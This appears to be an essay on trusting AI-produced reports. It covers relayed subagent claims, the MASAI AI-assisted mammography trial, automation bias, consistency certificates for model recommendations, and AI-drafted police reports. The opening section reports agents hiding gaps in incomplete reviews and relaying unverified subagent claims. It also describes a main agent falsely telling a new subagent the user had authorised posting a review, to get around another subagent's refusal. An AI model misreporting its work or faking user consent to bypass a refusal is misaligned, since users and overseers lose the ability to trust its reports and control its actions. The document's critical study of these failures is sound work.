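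### When one agent relays another's report

On large tasks, a main agent often hands parts of the work to subagents, which send back short summaries. If a subagent runs the tests, the main agent's report that they passed is hearsay. The main agent's log may contain only the subagent's claim, so the reader has to find the subagent's log to see the result. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

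Doubts raised during an investigation can be missing from the final report. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent was investigating why an app played no sound. A delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any sound. The final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio, though no test had isolated it as the cause.

Delegation still has benefits. Smyth and colleagues ran six models 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, because more agents can open more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent hid the gap in its report 94% of the time, up from 81%. The extra coverage outweighed this for the reader, since a report with no admitted gap was more likely to come from a complete review when agents used subagents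 (69%) than when they worked alone (48%). The experiment doesn't show whether the main agents passed on false claims or made up their own.

A main agent can also give false reports to its subagents. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes a subagent that refused to post a code review because a message from another agent isn't the user's consent. The main agent, Fable 5.1, then started a new subagent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted, though the user had typed only "post". A safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

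Agents also pass on claims through written notes, since an agent that resumes a long task often starts from the notes of an earlier session. The agent that miscounted the files had put its wrong total in a status file, where a later agent could have taken it as fact. If the software attached the evidence to each claim, such as the directory listing for a file total, the test output for "passed" and the user's exact message for any claim of permission, the next agent could check that evidence instead of trusting the summary.

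## AI reading of mammograms

The evidence that AI systems read images reliably is much stronger for mammograms than for pill bottles or traffic lights. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared screening with and without AI in more than 100,000 women. It counted the cancers that screening found and those that appeared later.

The trial tested radiologists who worked with Transpara, a program that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. Radiologists made every decision about whether to call a woman back. The results therefore don't show whether to believe a chatbot's description of a mammogram. Some chatbots can pass X-ray tests without the X-rays by using clues in the wording of the questions. Such clues can't explain the trial's results, because Transpara receives no question.

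### The MASAI trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists normally read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations they would read.

In the AI group studied by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), one radiologist read the examinations that the program scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists knew the score, and if it was 8 or higher, they read the images first without the program's marks and then with them. They were instructed to recall any woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The program gave no score for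 about one examination in 130, whereas a model that has mirages would have given a reading anyway. Those examinations got standard reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

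| | With AI | Standard double reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
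| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and practically the same number of false alarms. The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly did, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. That range includes no change, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

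Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it. The published rates imply a much smaller difference in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings: about 82 with AI and 93 without. Chance may explain part of this gap. If it does not, most of the additional cancers would, without AI, have been found at a later screening, or never found because they grew too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis, the detection of such harmless cancers, nor deaths from breast cancer.

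### What the trial gives the radiologist and the patient

For a reliabilist, MASAI is close to ideal because it measured how often a process leads to the truth. That process consists of the program, the radiologists and the rules for single and double reading, all working together. A recall multiplies the odds that a woman has cancer by about 54 (80.5% divided by 1.5%), and an all-clear reduces them to about a fifth of what they were (19.5% divided by 98.5%).

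The trial gives a reductionist the kind of positive reason that Fricker asks for to trust this source on this subject. Every clinic that uses the same arrangement can rely on the trial's results, whereas a household would need 299 correct readings in a row to build a comparable track record for a label-reading chatbot. On the assurance view, the radiologist's part matters most because a radiologist, unlike a score, takes responsibility for the result.

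The patient has all this only at second hand. She receives a letter with the result, and perhaps a leaflet that mentions the trial. She knows from her own experience that someone took the images, but she can't read them, and she didn't check the trial's biopsies. If at least some of a hearer's reasons must come from something other than testimony, she has very little to go on. Lackey's hybrid view fits her better, since on that view weaker reasons are enough if the clinic is in fact reliable.

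Women given an all-clear still have some risk of cancer. In the AI group, about 7.9 women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared afterwards, compared with about 1.6 in 1,000 among those given an all-clear. It is therefore accurate for a letter to say "we found no signs of cancer", but "you do not have cancer" is slightly too strong.

### Which class of cases a mammogram belongs to

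Reliability belongs to a type of process, and every reading of a mammogram is an instance of many types. The same reading might be one by AI and a radiologist, one of a dense breast, one with version 1.7 of Transpara, and one on a Tuesday. These types can have different error rates, so a reliabilist has to say which type determines whether a belief based on the reading is justified. This is the generality problem again, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in 1998. If the type is so narrow that it covers only this reading, its reliability is either 100% or zero, and every true belief counts as justified.

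MASAI supports some choices of process type better than others. The higher sensitivity held across ages and breast densities for invasive cancers, but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules. All the readings took place at one centre in Malmö, with one make of scanner and 16 radiologists, 15 of whom had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. A hospital with less experienced staff would be using a different process, even with the same software.

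Larger studies can't remove the problem entirely, because narrower types contain fewer cases. The AI group had about 420 cancers. Dividing them into ten equal subgroups by scanner, age and so on would leave 42 in each. If screening found 34 of those 42, the true sensitivity for that subgroup could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 90%.

A hospital can still choose a sensible type. It should include a feature if there is evidence that the feature affects accuracy, and otherwise pool the cases. It can ignore the day of the week, but should keep scanners and software versions as part of the type until someone has tested them. This isn't the exact principle that critics demand of reliabilists, but a careful person would judge the evidence this way.

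Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran Transpara on 117,709 past Norwegian examinations from another make of scanner. Version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found without AI. The comparable share in MASAI's first 80,000 women was 85%, so the scores seem to carry over well to another scanner and country. The study can't show whether Norwegian radiologists would use the scores as well as the radiologists in Malmö did.

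The software version made more difference. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the same cancers, a clear improvement. But 11 of the 737 cancers lost the top score, and under MASAI's rules they would have had only one reader. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the total fell by only one even though almost a quarter of the cases had changed. Version 2.1 had been available to clinics for over a year when Gommers and colleagues published the final MASAI results. A woman whose clinic has updated its software can't simply apply the trial's figures to her own result.

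### Local validation and monitoring

A hospital can test a system on its own past examinations before anyone relies on it. The hospital runs the software on a few years of images from patients whose cancer outcomes it already knows, and compares the results with the published ones. It can run each updated version on the same images. Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms for this purpose, and they also call for continuous monitoring wherever clinics use such systems.

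Sánchez describes how a system's failures can go unnoticed without such checks. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of dangerous reactions to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not noticed how often the model was wrong, because they deal with alerts one patient at a time.

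Some faults show up sooner than others. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a week and the program normally gives 100 of them the top score. If it gives 150 the top score one week, something has probably changed, perhaps a scanner setting. Staff can see this before any diagnoses are made. A fall in the cancer detection rate from 6.4 to 5.0 per 1,000 women is much more serious but harder to notice. The clinic would need about 24,000 examinations, or almost six months, for an 80% chance of detecting it, and counting interval cancers takes two years.

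Other countries are running trials too. England launched one in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### How wrong suggestions affect radiologists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

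| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a real system's would be, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that experience reduces the effect without removing it, but its results don't predict how many errors a clinic would see.

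A newer experiment looked at cancers that the AI had missed. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published it in July 2026. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they read alone, but only 39% when they had the AI's output. According to the conference abstract *Automation bias in action* (2026), they fixed their gaze on these cases 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. That difference is small, so the readers may have dismissed tumours they saw more often than they overlooked them.

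*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by contrast, found that radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, were more accurate overall with AI. The two results are compatible, because a system can help on most cases and do harm on the few it gets wrong.

Warnings may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training about AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them faulty advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage whether doctors thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so some of what people call automation bias may be ordinary trust in advice.

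MASAI's designers expected the scores to influence radiologists and tried to use that influence. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and that a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores had caused no harmful bias, because false positives didn't increase. That is weak evidence, since too much trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers, not false alarms. The later figures on interval cancers are more reassuring, but they are averages for the whole group. In MASAI's first 80,000 women, single radiologists who knew the score found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, while pairs of Norwegian radiologists without AI had found 0.4 per 1,000 in the same range. The MASAI figure is based on only six cancers and the two groups of women differed in age, so the gap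 is only a reason to look further.

### Whether a radiologist adds independent evidence

Hospitals often present human review as a safeguard, but how much it protects patients depends on the kind of error. It helps a great deal with false alarms, because radiologists can look at the area the program marked and judge it. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, the program gave the top score to 2,875 examinations. Radiologists recalled only 416 of these women and found cancer in 208, which is 7.2% of those with the top score and 50% of those recalled.

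Review helps much less with cancers that the program misses, because nothing directs the radiologist to them. Suppose a program fails to flag 20 out of 100 cancers. At the rates in the Nottingham experiment, radiologists working alone would find about 14 of these 20 and miss 6. With the program's output, they would find about 8 and miss 12. A manager who assumed that the two readings were independent would therefore expect about 6 missed cancers instead of 12.

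One remedy is to hide the AI's result until the radiologists have decided. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Clinics might prefer MASAI's arrangement partly because it takes less work.

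Hiding the program's result from radiologists doesn't make its errors completely independent of theirs either, since a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. In the Norwegian data, Transpara 1.7 gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found and to 45% of the interval cancers, which they had not found. If the program's errors were independent of the radiologists', the two figures should be about equal, although some interval cancers may not have been visible at the time. The program gave the top score to only 10% of all examinations, so 45% is still far better than chance. A result that radiologists haven't seen yet can therefore add real evidence, though less than the program's overall accuracy suggests.

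### How sure one must be before acting

A probability of 7% is enough for some decisions and much too low for others. Let B be the benefit of acting on a report that turns out to be true, and C the cost of acting on one that turns out to be false. If p is the probability that the report is true, acting has an expected value of

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when p is greater than C/(B + C).

Suppose the program flags a possible cancer, and the decision is whether to recall the woman for more tests. A needless recall causes anxiety and perhaps a biopsy. If we count that harm as 1 and the benefit of finding a cancer early as 49, the threshold for recall is a cancer probability of 1/(49 + 1), or 2%. The table gives, for each score, the share of women in whom radiologists found cancer in MASAI's first analysis.

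| Score | Women | Cancers found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.02% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 0.47% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 7.2% |
| Riskiest 1% | 490 | 136 | 27.8% |

If the score were the only evidence, the clinic should recall every woman with a 10 and nobody else. Once a radiologist has examined the images, the clinic should apply the threshold to the updated probability, so it can be right to recall only 416 of the 2,875.

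Suppose the decision is whether to operate, and that an unnecessary operation does as much harm as a necessary one does good. The threshold rises to 50%, and even the riskiest 1% of women are well below it, so doctors take a biopsy first. Before screening, the odds that a woman has a cancer that screening will find are about 1 to 162. Justifying an operation therefore requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above 162, whereas 3.3 is enough for a recall.

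### Do the stakes affect justification itself?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that higher stakes can make it wrong to act on a belief. Some philosophers think higher stakes can also remove the justification for the belief. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended this view, now called pragmatic encroachment, in a 2002 paper with an example about testimony. You are about to take a train from Boston, and a stranger tells you that it stops at Foxboro. If you are only curious, it seems fine to believe this without checking. If your career depends on getting to Foxboro, it seems you should check, even though you have the same evidence.

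Two women might get the same all-clear letter after a mammogram. One just wants to know whether she has cancer. The other is about to start a hormone treatment that would be dangerous if she had an undiagnosed breast cancer. It would sound odd for the second woman to say, "I know I don't have cancer, but I'd better have another scan before I start." Fantl and McGrath can explain why. On their view, if she knew she didn't have cancer, she could rely on that in deciding what to do, and since she can't rely on it, she doesn't know.

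Their opponents, often called purists, hold that justification depends only on evidence and other things connected with the truth. They can point out that the second woman would lose her justification by learning about a drug, which has nothing to do with whether she has a tumour, and get it back if her doctor cancelled the prescription. They explain the odd sentence by saying that both women may be justified in thinking cancer very unlikely, but the second needs a lower probability before she acts.

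The purists' account seems simpler for AI readings, because the threshold already explains why the two women should act differently. It also lets a clinic publish one set of figures for all its patients, who can then apply their own thresholds. But people don't always think in probabilities, and the stakes affect whether a doctor should flatly say "You're fine", whichever side is right about belief.

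### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

Most uses of AI will never have a trial like MASAI, so people will have to rely on weaker evidence. One alternative is to start a system under close supervision and gradually reduce the supervision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of topical products. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and from then on review a weekly sample.

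If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without an error, it could be as high as 0.6%. That may well be good enough for acne creams, where a wrong choice usually does little harm, but not for drugs that can kill.

These figures also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they see the AI's choice before making their own, automation bias could lead them to approve some bad prescriptions, and the system would seem more reliable than it is. Pilots of this kind could reduce the problem by asking physicians to choose a treatment first for some patients and then comparing the choices. Agreement with a physician is still weaker evidence than MASAI's, which came from biopsies and two years of follow-up. But staged review tests the current system on the patients who will use it, so there is less doubt about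 which class of cases the results apply to than with a trial carried out elsewhere.

### Consistency tests when nobody knows the right answer

Sometimes there is no biopsy and no expert answer to compare with. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for such cases, based on whether a language model keeps to its recommendation when the question changes. The certificate has four levels of test:

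1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Reword it or change the order of the options.
3. Add reasonable details that make the situation more specific.
4. Move to a broader or related situation.

A recommendation that fails either of the first two tests gets no warrant. One that fails the third gets conditional warrant, one that fails only the fourth gets basic warrant, and one that passes all four gets strong warrant. For example, a model might recommend one of two job candidates but drop that recommendation if told that the job involves travel. The recommendation has conditional warrant, so the user should find out whether the job involves travel before relying on it.

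Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on choices between two options. Recommendations with higher certificates tended to be ones people independently agreed on, and this association was statistically significant for six of seven models. This supports using the certificate to measure how widely a recommendation holds, but not whether it is correct, because people can agree and be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc also distinguish warrant from correctness.

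Consistency is even weaker evidence for observation reports. A model that reports "no fracture" for every scan would give the same answer however often one asked and however one worded the question. Answers that change when the question is repeated or reworded are a good reason to distrust a report, but consistent answers are only a slight reason to trust it. Fazla and colleagues measured how well agreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones on medical images. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they counted how often the right one had higher agreement. Guessing would score 50%, and the twelve models, most of them older and open, scored between 51% and 66%.

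A consistency test for images would therefore also have to change the image, as with the scans of broken and unbroken arms. Replacing one woman's mammogram with another's should often change the program's score, and a tester can check this without knowing who has cancer. But to learn whether the program responds correctly, somebody has to find out which women had cancer.

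## Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

Few arrests produce evidence that can settle whether the police report was accurate, the way a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right about a mammogram. Police reports are often the only official accounts of incidents. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2025) points out that these reports influence decisions about charges, detention and plea bargains.

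In many American police departments, an AI system now writes the first draft of an officer's report. The best-known product is Draft One, which Axon, the country's largest supplier of police body cameras, launched in 2024. Axon says about 600 departments use it and have produced some 600,000 reports, figures that rawveg repeats in *AI Writes the Police Report*.

### From a recording to "I observed"

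Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) and Axon's *Draft One User Guide* describe the main steps:

1. The officer uploads the recording, and speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript.
2. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative in the style of a police report.
3. The officer corrects the narrative, fills in any blanks and signs it.
4. The officer pastes it into the department's records or sends it to a supervisor.

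According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Axon's model is a variant of ChatGPT that receives only what people said, not the video. Axon instructs it to leave a marked blank when it lacks a detail such as a suspect's height. Code Four, a rival, uses both speech and video.

Suppose an officer stops a car and asks the driver whether he has been drinking. He says he has had two beers, and she then says, "Keep your hands out of there." The draft might read, "The driver said he had consumed two beers. I observed him reach into the glove box." The first sentence comes from recorded speech. The second is a guess based on her warning, because the model did not have the video.

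If the driver did reach into the glove box, "I observed" is true of the officer, who saw it. But the draft would have contained the same sentence if he had reached into a bag instead, because the transcript would have been the same. The sentence doesn't depend on what she saw unless she checks it against her memory.

A first-person draft can also include things the officer never noticed. Draft One can combine transcripts from several officers' cameras, so one officer's draft might include a threat that only a colleague heard. Fortune (2024) reports that when a police sergeant in Oklahoma City tried the tool in 2024, the draft included a colleague's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant didn't remember hearing. The detail was useful, but the sergeant could honestly report only that it was on the recording.

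### A frog and some less obvious errors

In December 2025, the FOX 13 News story *Ribbit ribbit!* reported that a police report drafted by the AI tool Draft One described an officer in Heber City, Utah, turning into a frog. A sergeant explained that the body camera had picked up the Disney film "The Princess and the Frog", which was playing in the background.

The city's police chief, Parker Sever, had already told a similar story about another department. According to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), he told the city council in late October about a report from West Jordan, where his son-in-law works. In that version the film was "Harry Potter". Heber City didn't start its own trial until about a week before 10 November. There may have been two reports of an officer becoming a frog, or the same report may have been attributed to both departments,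 so it is unclear where this happened and which product was responsible.

The frog error is so obvious that nobody would charge a suspect because of it. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) contrasts it with a report that says a suspect reached *into* his waistband when he only reached *toward* it. Reaching into it might justify a search or a shooting, and a supervisor could not tell from the report that the word was wrong.

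Errors can also enter in the transcript, before the language model writes anything. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper, partly on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these invented passages were harmful, for instance because they added violence. Whisper invented more when speakers paused for longer, which is a concern for police recordings with long silences. The tests date from 2023 and cover only one system, so the 1% figure isn't Draft One's current error rate.

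*A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (Adams et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on Draft One's quality. Ninety-two experienced police supervisors rated 80 reports from a randomised trial without being told that officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Adams et al. found no difference in overall quality.

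The accuracy result is only moderately strong, with a p-value of 0.038 in one of six comparisons. If the tool made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about 21%. All six estimates were unfavorable to the AI-assisted reports, which is more suggestive, but the same people rated all six qualities. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained.

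The study's findings about review are more troubling. The supervisors could not tell which reports were AI-assisted. They noticed that the AI-assisted reports were less complete, as one would expect of drafts based only on speech, but they approved about 22% of both kinds. Sever expects supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports in Heber City. They may catch an absurd error like the frog, but they weren't at the scene and can't catch a plausible mistake without the recording.

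### Whether the drafts save time

Sever told KPCW in May 2026 that a report that used to take an hour now takes about ten minutes. Axon's customer surveys suggest a total saving of 300,000 hours, or about half an hour per report. But *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) found no time saving in a randomised trial with 85 participants. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved on writing.

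Police in Hertfordshire, England, had worse results in a trial of a different tool, which drafted witness statements from interviews with victims of domestic abuse, so the "I" in each draft was the victim. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that these statements were harder to read than statements written by officers. The work also took 18.5 minutes longer per incident, according to figures that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quotes from Ian Adams, who led both studies of Draft One.

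Newer versions may be faster, but any time saved depends on how carefully officers check the draft. An officer who finishes a report in ten minutes can't have replayed an hour of footage, so they must be vouching for it mostly from memory.

### The assurance view

On the assurance view, the signature matters because it makes somebody answerable for what the report says. The view's best-known defenders, Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, distinguish telling people something from giving them evidence of it. Mud on an officer's boots is evidence that she crossed a field, whether or not she wants anyone to know. It is much weaker evidence if she put it there to make people think so. But when she says "I crossed the field", she openly intends her words as a reason to believe her, and they count as a reason because she intends this.

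Moran argues that speakers give hearers this reason by taking responsibility for the truth of what they say. A hearer can refer doubters to the speaker and blame the speaker if the statement is false. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) gives a definition in which the hearer's justification comes from this relationship between two people, and the speaker's assurance is not itself evidence.

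Álvarez and Espinosa also describe Paul Faulkner's related idea that people who trust a speaker expect their dependence to motivate the speaker to be honest. A judge who signs a search warrant depends on the officer in this way, and the officer knows it. Nobody expects a language model to be motivated in this way, even when someone might go to prison.

A speaker's guarantee gives little reason to believe a statement if the speaker is usually wrong. An officer with poor eyesight can take full responsibility for a description of a man 200 metres away, but that doesn't make the description reliable. Defenders of the assurance view can add that the speaker must also be reliable, but then reliability seems to provide most of the reason for belief. In a related objection, Jennifer Lackey argues that someone who overhears a statement meant for another person has received no assurance, yet seems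 to have as much reason to believe it. A defence lawyer who reads a report that an officer wrote for prosecutors is in much the same position.

One answer is that taking responsibility makes speakers more careful. According to *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), people who assert something should stake some of their reputation on it, so that others can keep track of how reliable they are and question them. This is a good reason to want a named officer to take responsibility for a report. But it makes the officer's guarantee valuable partly as evidence, which is closer to reductionism than Moran's view is.

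### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply similar ideas to machines. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending it with reasons. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Only something that can be held responsible for its claims can assert anything.
2. Machines can't be held responsible.
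3. So machines can't assert anything, and their output alone gives nobody a reason to believe it.
4. People can therefore rely on the output only if some person vouches for it.

Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green, and it can't be asked to defend its claim. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the squawk. A chatbot can produce the sentence "red things are coloured", but it can't stop at a red light or answer for failing to.

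The person vouching for the machine is usually assumed to be someone such as a manufacturer or regulator. They need some way to tell whether the machine works, but not necessarily an explanation of how it works. A good record over time can be enough. If the machine turns out to be wrong, relying on its output may excuse the person who vouched for it, but doesn't justify the claim.

But Sparrow and Flenady also allow people to observe a machine, conclude that its output tracks something, and form beliefs on that basis. Suppose a user has checked 299 of a chatbot's label readings and found them all correct. If the user counts as the person vouching, the gap closes whenever someone has good evidence, and the view demands little more than reductionism does. If someone else must vouch, it is hard to see what that person would add. It seems a user can rely on a reliable report without anyone vouching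 for it, as long as the user has reason to think it reliable.

Their worry about fairness is stronger. They warn that organisations may hold people responsible for machine output they can't check. A department does this when it requires officers to sign for everything in a draft, including what only a colleague's camera recorded.

### Whether a model can assert

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also concludes that models can't assert, but argues from respect instead of responsibility. In Almotahari's sense, to assert something is to give one's word as part of a joint inquiry. This requires the ability to take proper account of what the other person wants to find out, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. People owe such respect in return to those who show it. You owe someone an apology if you walk away while they are answering your question, but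 you owe a model nothing if you close the chat window while it is answering. Almotahari infers that models don't have discursive respect for their users, and therefore can't assert.

The inference is open to doubt. The reason we owe models no courtesy may be that nothing we do can hurt them, rather than that they can't take account of what we want to know. Almotahari anticipates this objection and replies that respect of the relevant kind is partly defined by the duty it creates. A critic could accept this definition and still think that a model might do everything for a user that a cooperative speaker does, even if the user could never owe it an apology.

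Even if the argument succeeds, model output could still be useful. Almotahari allows that models might pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does, or as macaques do with their calls. Freiman and Miller point out that passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. On Almotahari's view, passengers can still learn it from the computer, though perhaps in a different way.

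### What the officer's signature guarantees

On either argument, nobody has asserted the draft's "I observed" until an officer adopts it. The officer seems ideal for this, having been at the scene, but reading the draft could change what they remember. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, raised this worry in The Park Record, pointing out that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations into their own memories.

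Suppose the officer at the traffic stop vaguely remembers that the driver moved his hand. She reads in the draft that he reached into the glove box, begins to picture it that way, and then confirms the sentence from memory. Her memory isn't independent evidence for the sentence, because reading the sentence shaped it. Siegel's Jill makes the same mistake when her expectation that Jack is angry makes his face look angry to her, and she takes that look as proof of his anger.

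By default, Draft One asks officers to acknowledge that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". If the draft has shaped the officer's recollection, the report will match what she remembers, and she can sign sincerely and truthfully even if the driver never touched the glove box.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 statements in a set of drafts are false. An officer who remembers the events independently of the drafts corrects eight of them, leaving 2% false. An officer who has come to remember the events as the drafts describe them corrects only three, leaving 7%. Both officers sign their reports and accept the same responsibility, so a signature doesn't show which reports are more accurate. A defence lawyer can cross-examine either officer, but cross-examination is less useful when a witness sincerely remembers something that didn't happen.

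The officer's signature therefore provides the guarantee that Moran describes, but not the independent confirmation that readers are likely to take it for. The trials of Draft One measured speed and quality, so how often drafts change officers' memories is unknown. The risk may also vary within a report. A draft is unlikely to make an officer remember a frog that wasn't there, but it could easily change their memory of where a hand was.

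Software can at least test whether officers read the drafts. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, used a Draft One setting that inserts obvious errors, which deputies must remove before they can continue. The office decided not to keep Draft One, partly because the extra checking reduced the time saved. Removing the planted errors shows that a deputy read the text, but it is little evidence that the deputy would catch subtle mistakes. Sever hadn't heard of the setting when The Park Record asked him about it.

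### Disclosure laws in California and Utah

Utah's SB 180 took effect on 7 May 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*. It requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. Any report written partly or wholly with generative AI must include a disclaimer and the author's certification. A 2026 Utah bill, SB 205, proposed changes to the policy rules but kept the disclaimer and certification requirements.

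California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and agencies had to adopt the required policy by 1 January 2026. The law goes further than Utah's. The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must verify that the facts in the report are "true and correct", according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* analysis. The agency must keep an audit trail and retain the first draft for as long as the final report.

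| Duty | California | Utah | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Yes | Yes | Whether AI helped write the report, but not which sentences |
| Signed certification | Yes | Yes | Who is responsible for the report |
| Keeping the first draft | Yes | No | What changed between the draft and the final report |
| Audit trail | Yes | No | Who used the tool, and which recordings it drew on |

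California's certification is a stronger promise than Draft One's default wording because it covers the facts, not just the officer's recollection. It may be too strong for some sentences. For example, the sergeant in Oklahoma City could not verify the colour of the car from memory, and would have had to replay the recording or ask the colleague who mentioned it.

The label gives readers a reason for caution but doesn't help them find the errors. Comparing the first draft with the final report helps more. If the driver reaches "into" the glove box in the draft but "towards" it in the final report, the officer evidently corrected the draft. If the two are identical, either the draft was right or nobody checked it properly. A reader needs the recording to find out which, and needs the video for anything that made no sound.

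California also provides that an AI draft, unlike the official report, isn't an officer's statement. This fits the idea that nobody has asserted the words until someone takes responsibility for them. It also means a defence lawyer can't treat a sentence cut from the draft as something the officer once claimed. LCW, a law firm, reads SB 524 as requiring agencies to keep all drafts, but the bill's official digest mentions only the first draft.

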